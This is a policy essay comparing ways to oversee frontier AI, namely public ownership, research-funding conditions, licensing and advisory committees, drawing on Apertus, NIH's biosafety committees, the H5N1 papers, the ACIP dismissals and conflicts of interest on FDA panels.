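Switzerland's model, Apertus, came out in September 2025. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this version took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than two-thirds of the threshold at which Senator Sanders's bill would start to count a model.

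California's CalCompute plan is for a public computing cluster, not a model. The state's AI law, SB 53, provides for a 14-member consortium of academics, technical experts, labour representatives and public-interest advocates to design the cluster, which would belong to the University of California if possible. But this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

The most ambitious plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that middle-sized economies outside the United States and China build frontier models together. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on foreign AI, which its owners could restrict or withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind. Like Forethought, it cites Intelsat as a precedent, but its proposed partnership would have no dominant American member.

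| | Apertus | CalCompute | Multinational partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | California, through its state university if possible | Member states, not yet named |
| Budget | Roughly 20 million Swiss francs for the wider research programme, plus computing time | None until the legislature provides it | No total; tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure |
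| Scale | 70 billion parameters | Not set | At or near the frontier |
| Governance | University researchers, who publish their work | A 14-member consortium designs it | Member states oversee managers who run it day to day |

The cost of reaching the frontier is rising fast. Abecassis and colleagues start from $480 million for the leading training run of 2025 and multiply by 2.4 each year, which gives about $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster for the 2028 run would cost another $20.6 billion. They warn that such figures are unreliable, and theirs may be far too low. They projected about $1.2 billion for 2026, while Amodei had expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

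The partnership would rely heavily on five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have about half as many chips as the United States had in October 2025, by the blueprint's estimate, although newer chips would be more powerful. Most of the chips would also come from American companies, so the US government could restrict the supply, even though the project is meant to reduce dependence on it.

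The blueprint gives a more optimistic account of staffing. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who were born in those other countries and left long ago. The partnership would have to persuade them to move back.

### What a public developer adds to oversight

Building a public model gives officials no right to inspect a private one. For example, an engineer who worked on Apertus, Switzerland's public model, knows no more about OpenAI's unreleased models than other outsiders do.

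An engineer who has trained a large model would make a better inspector than one who hasn't, because they know which test results look suspicious and which questions a company might prefer to avoid. A public laboratory could give AI regulators the kind of expertise Norway's civil servants built up in oil, if some of its staff later worked for the regulators rather than for private companies.

A public developer can also set a standard. The Apertus team left out data from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it, even if the data was collected before they asked. If a private company tells a regulator that this is impractical, the regulator can cite Apertus as a working example. The company can reply that Apertus is much weaker than its own models, so the example is more persuasive on questions about data and transparency than on the dangers of the most capable systems.

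Those dangers are the best argument for building a public model at the frontier, where its developers would face the same problems as private companies. But the government would then be adding another competitor to the race. Its developers would want the newest chips and an early release, and ministers would want results for the money. Somebody would have to inspect the public laboratory as strictly as the private ones, which would bring back the conflict between the government's roles as owner and regulator.

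A government that only wants oversight has cheaper options. The $480 million that the leading training run cost in 2025 would pay 960 researchers $500,000 each for a year. A cluster like CalCompute could give them the machines to test private models, if the law also gave them access to those models. Better oversight is not a strong reason to build a public frontier model, though a country that fears losing access to foreign AI may still want its own.

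### A state that escapes oversight

Anthropic's refusal in February also illustrates the most serious objection to public ownership. The government wanted to use a powerful tool without restrictions, and a private company publicly said no. If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have replaced any manager who objected, and the public might never have heard about the request.

A ruler who wants to spy on opponents or ignore an election result usually needs analysts, police officers and soldiers to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. AI that could do their work would remove much of that protection. It could also allow more surveillance than any agency could staff. Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January 2026 essay. The danger is greatest where the strongest AI belongs to an institution that already has an army and a police force.

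The usual checks might not work well against such a state. The same government would build, use and regulate the AI, often in secret. Congress would learn mainly what the executive chose to disclose. Courts often defer to the government on military matters. When judges refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, they weighed the military's needs against what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. Elections would continue, but a government that could closely monitor its opponents would have an advantage in them.

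Hegseth answered that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and there is a democratic argument for that objection. Voters can remove a president, but private ownership leaves great power with a few executives, such as Amodei, whom voters did not elect and cannot remove. However, those executives cannot arrest anyone, and the state can regulate or prosecute them. The argument would be stronger if a company's AI grew so capable that the government could no longer restrain the company.

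Supporters of public ownership can also point out that a government can misuse AI models without owning the company that makes them, by buying access from whichever company sets the fewest conditions. An openly public laboratory might be easier to hold to account, because the First Amendment and freedom-of-information laws apply to government bodies. This argument is reasonable for a civilian laboratory that publishes its work, but secrecy rules would block much of that scrutiny at a military one.

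Dividing ownership would help more. Abecassis and colleagues argue that member states with different interests would find it harder than a single owner would to withhold a technology from everyone else. Schneier and Sanders would put data centres under local or regional owners, who might refuse to run an abusive system. A government could also publish its models, as the Swiss universities did, so that it had no exclusive capability that it could abuse. But publishing a dangerous model would also give it to criminals, so this approach suits only models that are safe for anyone to have.

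All of these protections assume that a government will obey a court or a partner that tells it to stop. Truman obeyed when he lost in court, and ordered the steel mills returned to their owners that same day. Returning a mill ends the government's control of it, but a government that had seized an AI company could return the company and keep a copy of the model.

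## Gene and pathogen research: advisory committees backed by research funding

A government can also set rules for laboratories it does not own by funding their research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has attached safety rules for genetic engineering to its grants since 1976. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) drafted these rules. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH money, although the committee could not fine anyone or close a laboratory.

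A later committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), advises on research that might help someone start an epidemic. It has had less influence over individual experiments, partly because it received its best-known case after NIH had paid for the work and the scientists had finished it.

### How advice became a condition of grants

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. When the technique was new, nobody knew whether an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974, researchers led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The letter also called for a conference and for a National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines, according to a timeline from the National Academies. NIH created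 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October.

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The participants, mostly scientists, agreed that research should resume, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The RAC held its first meeting immediately afterwards and spent about a year turning that principle into detailed rules, which NIH issued in June 1976.

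The RAC could only make recommendations to NIH's director. Once the director adopted them, NIH made compliance a condition of its grants. Each funded institution also had to set up a biosafety committee to check its researchers' plans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching course on biosecurity. The guidelines later required each local committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. For the most sensitive experiments, researchers also needed the RAC's review and the director's approval.

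The funding condition let the RAC read a proposal before the experiment began, question the researcher at a public meeting and recommend changes. The NIH director usually followed its advice. A university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the guidelines in all such research, even if a company or charity was paying for it.

NIH sometimes punished people who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approvals, and he lost federal grants as a result.

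But NIH, like the Atomic Energy Commission, had a conflict of interest. It funded the research it oversaw, wanted that research to succeed, and employed the staff who ran the committee. Open meetings helped limit the problem, as did the later appointment of members from law, ethics and public policy.

### Companies that took no grants

The guidelines did not bind companies that funded their own research. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to look for ways to make every sector follow them. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none. Some local governments acted instead. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city.

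NIH then offered companies a voluntary version. A company could register its own biosafety committee and submit plans for large-scale production to the RAC, and NIH would protect its trade secrets. The leading firms generally took part, and the RAC reviewed plans to make insulin with engineered bacteria.

Companies had good reasons to join. Cooperation made a federal law less likely and reassured towns where they wanted to build. It would also have helped in court after an accident, since a jury might have judged a company harshly for ignoring a well-known federal standard. Many companies worked with university scientists who had to follow the guidelines anyway, and anyone who wanted to sell a medicine would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

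However, the companies joined while the rules were becoming easier to follow. The early fears had not come true, and NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1979. The companies' record is therefore weak evidence that companies would follow voluntary rules that became stricter and more expensive as a technology grew more dangerous.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

By 1990 the RAC was reviewing gene therapy, in which doctors try to treat a disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died four days after receiving experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. He had managed his condition with drugs and a strict diet, and had volunteered for a safety trial that was not expected to cure him.

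The RAC had reviewed the trial in 1995 and approved it after the researchers agreed to change how they would give the treatment. The FDA, which must also allow any trial of a new medicine, later had them reverse that change, and nobody told the RAC. By then the RAC had lost much of its power. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, had proposed abolishing it in 1996, and from 1997 it could discuss gene therapy trials in public but no longer approve or reject them.

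After the death, FDA investigators found that the Pennsylvania team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, which should have paused the trial. NIH then asked researchers running similar trials elsewhere for their records, and they disclosed 691 serious adverse events. NIH guidelines required them to report all of these, but they had previously reported only 39, fewer than 6%. An adverse event is any harm to a patient during a trial, whatever the cause, so the total does not measure how dangerous gene therapy was.

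Many of the missing reports had gone to the FDA, which could halt a trial but generally kept such reports confidential. The RAC held its public discussions without knowing about most of the side effects.

NIH's control over funding had worked better at making researchers seek approval than at making them report side effects. Researchers who needed approval had to go to the committee before starting, but the committee might never find out if one kept quiet about a side effect. The main penalty, cutting off a university's grants, was also too severe for late reports. It would have hurt hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong, so researchers had little reason to expect it. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania paid about $517,000 to settle the government's claims over the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

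### Why NIH ended the reviews

NIH and the FDA tightened their reporting rules after Gelsinger's death, and the RAC continued to discuss new trials in public. But gene therapy became more familiar, and much of the committee's work overlapped with the FDA's. NIH (2016) restricted the public reviews to selected trials, as the Institute of Medicine, an independent body of experts, had recommended.

Three years later NIH ended them, saying it wanted to streamline oversight and remove reporting that duplicated other requirements (NIH 2019). In a guide to the changes, NIH said it would no longer register new gene therapy trials, convene the RAC to review them, or accept safety reports on trials it had already registered. Local committees and the FDA would continue their own reviews.

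The journalist Melinda Young reported that the proposal had drawn 43 public comments, some for and some against. NIH had a good argument about duplication, since the RAC had not been able to reject a trial for more than 20 years. But NIH also closed its national database of gene transfer studies, which had let outsiders compare safety problems across trials. The FDA's files did not replace it because they were confidential.

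NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and widened the range of emerging biotechnologies it considered, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. The committee stopped examining individual trials and instead advised on general issues that NIH chose, such as the use of personal health data.

The new committee lasted about six years. Abrams (2026) found in *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that the health department ended it in June 2025 and recorded the decision as a cost-cutting measure. It cost about $421,000 a year, including staff. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, had told members of the decision by email that May, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

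The committee's formal end is less clear, because NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* lists a new charter filed in September 2025 and a final report dated that November. NIH may have renewed the charter only to let members finish the report. No statute required the committee to exist, so the officials it advised could close it.

The funding condition has outlasted the committee that wrote the original rules. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on biological hazards. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover all laboratory research involving such hazards at any institution with NIH funding, whoever paid for the project. Each institution would have to submit a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would need to approve every four years, according to a summary of the changes (NIH,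 2026).

### The bird flu papers

The NSABB first met in 2005, after the anthrax attacks of 2001 had made officials worry about dual-use research, which can be useful but could also help someone do harm. It considers a particular experiment only when the government asks it to, rather than reviewing proposals routinely.

In 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had funded both studies. That December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without key details because it feared bioterrorism or an accidental release, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reported.

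The government passed on the advice as a request, and the journals held the papers while officials tried and failed to find a workable way to share the details only with people who needed them. In January 2012, flu researchers also agreed to pause this type of experiment, much as the genetic engineers had in 1974.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers with additional data. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). The board still wanted some changes to Fouchier's text (CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*).

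The board was still only giving advice. NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012) stated that the recommendations would go to NIH's director and the health secretary, and that the health department would consult the rest of the government. NIH announced on 20 April that the secretary agreed with the board. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his paper to the journal, so the Netherlands, rather than the United States, had the clearest legal power over publication.

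By the time the board saw the papers, the modified viruses existed and NIH had already funded the work, so the board's advice could affect only what the scientists published. Officials seem to have recognised the problem, because a new government policy dated 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting, required agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they funded.

### New members and fewer meetings

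The board's independence was limited too. Its charter, in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, puts an NIH employee in charge of calling meetings and preparing agendas, and lets that employee end a meeting early. Michael Osterholm, who was on the losing side of the 12–6 vote, complained afterwards that NIH had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it wanted. NIH rejected the charge, but it had funded both studies and so had an interest in the outcome.

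After November 2012 the board did not meet for almost two years. In July 2014 the government dismissed the 11 remaining original members, nearly half of the board. Officials said they wanted new expertise, and these members had served well beyond a normal term. But the government replaced them all at once, soon after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories and shortly before a major policy review. Whatever the reason, the board lost most of its experience of the bird flu dispute just when it would have been useful.

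The review began that October, when the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research. This loosely defined term covers experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the concern was that some might make a virus more dangerous to people. The government asked the NSABB how to decide which projects to fund. After the board reported in 2016, the White House issued guidance on reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The board therefore helped design the new review system, but a different group of officials reviewed the projects.

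The board's work on its next assignment stopped in early 2020 because members were busy with the Covid-19 pandemic (NSABB, 2022). It did not meet again until February 2022, so it was inactive for most of a pandemic that had made its subject a major political issue. In March 2023 the board recommended a broader system of oversight, and a new policy followed in 2024.

Congress had given the board more protection in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* section now requires it to exist and to advise federal departments. Even so, NIH lists only five of a possible 25 voting members and no meeting after November 2024. The statute does not set a minimum number of members or meetings, so an administration can comply with most of its wording while seldom consulting the board.

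### The 2026 ban on federal funding

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. President Trump replaced that plan on 5 May with an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

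The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, arrived more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of several ways and could seriously harm society. If a proposal might fall into that category, the researcher and the university must assess its risks and plan how to keep the work out of that category. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

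Scientists and their universities are the first to judge their own proposals, which gives them a reason to describe the work as safe. To counter this, the policy lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which would make it easier to sue them for false claims if they lied.

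Bhattacharya welcomed the "explicit prohibition" in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Infectious disease experts said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the prohibition could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Waiting is already affecting researchers whose work officials have flagged, since NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept their projects on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements.

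Private research remains the largest gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted in 2025 that federal policy generally did not cover it. Under the new policy, a university with federal life-science funding must look for risky projects funded by others and report them every year, but is only encouraged to stop them. An institution with no federal money can ignore the rules, although this may count against it if it later applies for funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take a new law.

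### What could replace grants in AI

Frontier AI companies do not depend on research grants. A university biologist who loses NIH support may have no other source of funding, but OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money from investors and sell their models around the world. A government that wanted to put similar pressure on these companies to follow an AI committee's advice would have to control something else they needed.

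In AI, public contracts are the closest equivalent to research grants. Congress could require any company that sells AI to a federal agency to follow the committee's rules for all its models, including those it uses only internally. NIH already does this with universities. But a rich company can give up a contract more easily than a university can give up its grants, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed that a leading developer might do so even when it would lose a lot. The agency buying the models should not set the conditions, because it may want fewer safety limits, as that department did.

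The Constitution limits such conditions too. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make private groups adopt its views in return for funding. A contract that dictated the political views in a model's answers to every customer would probably fail for a similar reason. Requirements for testing and security would be easier to defend.

Companies would find it harder to do without computing power. But most suppliers of advanced chips and data centres are private, so the government could set conditions directly only for its own computers or for data centres on its land, and a developer that disliked the terms could build elsewhere. Congress could prevent this by forbidding chipmakers and cloud companies to supply any developer that had not gone through the committee's review, but it would then be regulating the industry rather than using its power as a funder.

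Since 1957, American nuclear reactor owners have had to show they could pay for an accident, up to a legal limit, and they mostly do this by buying insurance. If Congress similarly required AI developers to have insurance, insurers could refuse to cover a company that failed the committee's tests. This might work for common harms such as data breaches, because insurers could learn from past claims. It would work less well for a catastrophe that had never happened, because an insurer could only guess what to charge and would lose no more than the policy limit, however much damage the model did.

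A licence would be the strongest replacement for research funding, because it could bind a company with plenty of cash and no government customers. An AI committee could advise on licences, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards does for nuclear power. It would need to see a company's plans before a large training run as well as the test results before release. Otherwise, like the NSABB, it could end up discussing what to do about something that already existed.

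The licence would also need smaller penalties for missing reports. Few executives would believe that the government would shut down OpenAI over one late incident report, but a fine for each late report would be credible. Developers should send each report to the committee and the regulator at the same time, so that neither depends on the other to pass it on.

Neither system fully covers AI models that help design biological agents. The NSABB's last listed assignment was to advise on the risks of these models. The 2026 policy generally leaves purely computational research out of its funding ban, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would set up a group of officials to monitor the field instead. A scientist with a federal grant would therefore need a review before making a potentially dangerous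 virus that an AI model had designed, but the policy would not require the model's developer to seek approval before building or releasing the model.

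## American advisory committees on vaccines and AI: who can dismiss the advisers

An administration can often replace advisers whose conclusions it dislikes. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee, whose votes helped decide which vaccines insurers had to cover. Five months earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had ended an AI safety board whose members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A court later stopped Kennedy's new vaccine committee from working but did not bring back the old one.

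### What the 1972 law requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because it thought the government had too many committees and the public could not see what they did. An agency must file a charter before a committee can meet, and the charter expires after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute sets another term. Meetings are normally open, but the agency can close them to discuss classified information or trade secrets. A government employee approves the agenda and can end the meeting.

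The Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions it performs. It does not define balance, and courts give agencies a lot of freedom, within limits, to decide what it means. In 2020, for example, the federal appeals court in Boston revived a lawsuit by scientists against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had barred recipients of its grants from serving on its advisory committees.

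The Act does not protect members from dismissal. Under federal regulations, they serve "at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, unless a statute or the committee's founding document provides otherwise. An adviser with a four-year term therefore has no right to complete it. The balance rule offers some indirect protection, since an official who dismisses everyone must still appoint a balanced group of replacements.

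### Why the vaccine committee's votes mattered

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. Its working groups review the evidence on a vaccine and draft a recommendation, and the full committee votes on it in public. The CDC's director then decides whether to adopt the recommendation, as IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the groups that later sued Kennedy.

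Several laws tie insurance coverage and government spending on vaccines to these recommendations. Private insurers must cover a vaccine at no cost to the patient once the CDC has adopted ACIP's recommendation. The rules for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and for the veterans' health system also refer to the committee. Through the Vaccines for Children programme, the government buys vaccines on ACIP's list for children whose families might not be able to afford them. Many state rules refer to the committee or to the CDC's schedule.

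Congress never created ACIP by statute or specified who should serve on it, so the committee relied on its charter and its own procedures to choose members. Choosing a new member used to take about two years. Staff asked professional societies and universities for candidates, collected letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and passed the applications to a steering committee.

### Seventeen dismissals and a new schedule

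In May 2025 Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, bypassed ACIP by ordering the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He dismissed the whole committee on 9 June, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in it, and named the first replacements two days later. He also removed medical societies from its working groups, calling the societies special interest groups.

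The new committee soon changed several recommendations:

- In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
- In September it replaced the routine recommendation for Covid-19 vaccines with one that left the choice to patients and their doctors. It also recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, according to Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*.
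- In December it voted 8 to 3 to end the routine recommendation of a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus.

On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, made the largest change without consulting even Kennedy's own appointees on ACIP. He cut the number of vaccines that the agency routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries, and O'Neill consulted American officials and their counterparts in Japan, Germany and Denmark.

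### A court ruling and an empty committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and Judge Brian Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that they were likely to win. His *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that, even on the most generous reading, only six of ACIP's 15 current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency physician. Murphy accepted that many of them were distinguished in their own fields, but a vaccine committee needs members with expertise in vaccines.

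The government argued that courts could not review the schedule. Murphy asked whether they could review a CDC policy that encouraged people to have lunch with someone who had measles. The government's lawyer thought that would also be up to the agency. Murphy disagreed, partly because many laws give the committee's recommendations legal effect.

Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken. This put the June 2024 schedule back into effect, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes to* (2026). But he did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed. He also refused to choose which new members could stay, because selecting a committee was the agency's job.

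The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued that courts can review decisions based on an unbalanced committee's advice but not the appointments themselves. They complained that the order left the committee under a judge's control, and quoted a lawyer for the plaintiffs as saying that if Kennedy appointed more members, "you can rest assured that we will act".

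If every new appointment leads to another lawsuit, a health secretary could struggle to assemble even a well-qualified committee. At the hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said it was hard to know what harm the suspension was meant to address (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). Fourteen states and Pennsylvania's governor supported the medical groups in a brief led by Arizona's attorney general (Mayes, *Brief of Amici Curiae States of Arizona*, 2026).

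Meanwhile, the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings by October. Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the FDA approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, but the process for telling doctors how to use it had stalled. Rochelle Walensky, who directed the CDC under President Biden, told a conference that the committee had also been unable to consider an extra early measles dose during an outbreak.

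The health department wrote a new charter for ACIP in June 2026. Walensky said it narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* feared that Kennedy could use it to limit vaccines further. The department is accepting nominations until 31 December, so the committee may soon have enough members to meet.

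### Who replaced the committee's advice

Medical societies began publishing their own recommendations. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2026 schedule covers 18 diseases, and more than 12 societies representing over a million clinicians have endorsed it, according to YubaNet. The University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre set up the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews evidence and publishes its search methods so that others can check its conclusions.

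AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, said in September 2025 that its members would keep covering every vaccine that ACIP had recommended at the start of that month, but only until the end of 2026. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice. California also changed its law to use ACIP's recommendations from January 2025 as a baseline, which its own health department could update.

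These substitutes kept much of the old system working, but they could not replace its legal effects. States generally cannot tell large employers that insure their own workers what to cover, and a medical society cannot add to the list of vaccines that the federal government buys for children. Kennedy warned doctors that they might lose some legal protection if they followed the Academy where it differed from the CDC. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work a "Band-Aid" because they lacked the resources to do ACIP's job permanently.

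An AI committee would be harder to replace. Medical societies could replace ACIP's advice because researchers publish most of the important vaccine studies. If a president dismissed an AI committee that had been examining an unreleased model, outside experts would not have the model or its test results. The dismissed members might know of problems with the model but be unable to disclose them without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

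### The AI boards of 2022 to 2026

The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, following an executive order by President Biden. The board was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The 22 members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials also served.

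That November, the department published a framework drawn up with the board. It listed voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators, such as testing by developers of their models for dangerous abilities. The board had no power to demand test results from the companies its members ran, so it relied on what they chose to share.

The AI board lasted about nine months. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department dismissed all members of its advisory committees, citing a misuse of resources. They included the members of a cybersecurity board that was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. No statute required either board. The department had created the AI board under a law that also lets the secretary exempt committees from the 1972 Act, including its rules on balance and open meetings.

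The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis, because Congress required the Commerce Department to create it, in a law that took effect at the start of 2021. It advises the president on American competitiveness in AI, the workforce, legal accountability, and the state of the science, including progress towards artificial general intelligence. A subcommittee covers police use of AI. The law calls for members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. The Commerce Secretary named the first 27 in April 2022, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

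In its first report, in May 2023, the committee urged wider use of the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and proposed a chief official for responsible AI. The committee could not inspect a company or delay a model. Congress exempted it from the usual two-year expiry, so it still exists in law, but its members have no legal protection from dismissal. The founding members had three-year terms, which ended in 2025 unless the Commerce Department renewed them. The statute requires a report only once every three years, so a Commerce Secretary could leave the committee idle for long periods without breaking the law.

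Trump has relied instead on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he re-established in January 2025 with up to 24 members and an emphasis on AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, were its co-chairs. The first members he named, in March 2026, included Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Almost all of them were executives, founders or investors. The council covers science in general and has no special duty to examine AI models. The president can change its membership at any time.

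### Should AI companies advise on AI?

Company executives know things that outside advisers do not, such as how a training run went, which safety tests are easy to pass and what an unreleased model can do. An outsider might recommend a precaution that no company could carry out, or miss a simple one that several already use. Executives who helped write voluntary rules may also be more willing to follow them.

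But these executives could lose a great deal of money if the government followed strict advice, and they can decide what to tell the other advisers. A company could mislead a committee without lying, by describing ten tests that its model had passed and leaving out the one it was still worried about.

The best evidence on how such interests affect votes comes from drug regulation. The FDA asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new medicines, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting for its drug, and those who sat on that company's advisory board but no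 competitor's had almost five times the odds.

If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, these odds would mean about a 60% chance for a member tied only to its maker, and 83% for one on the maker's advisory board. The payments may not explain the whole difference, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

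Biased members do not necessarily change the result of a vote. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA advisory meetings and found that 28% of members and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict of interest. Excluding them would usually have made the vote less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed any majority.

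Disclosure before the meeting can also miss money that comes later. Charles Piller (2018) reported in the *Science* investigation *Hidden conflicts?* that 40 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000. An AI researcher on a government committee might similarly hope for a job at an AI company, where the pay could be far higher.

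Pham-Kanter's result on competitors suggests that rival companies' interests may cancel out when a committee judges a single product. An adviser from Google has little reason to be lenient toward an OpenAI model. But this rivalry would not help with a proposal to license every frontier model, because all the companies might oppose it. The homeland security board and the president's council mostly faced such broad questions, and their executive members had much stronger ties to their companies than an occasional consultant has to a drug company.

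The FDA's committees often include an industry representative who can join the discussion but not vote, and the company seeking approval presents its evidence and answers questions. An AI committee could adopt the same compromise and require companies to hand over full test results, so that it would not need their executives as members. Its voting members would need to give up shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before working for one.

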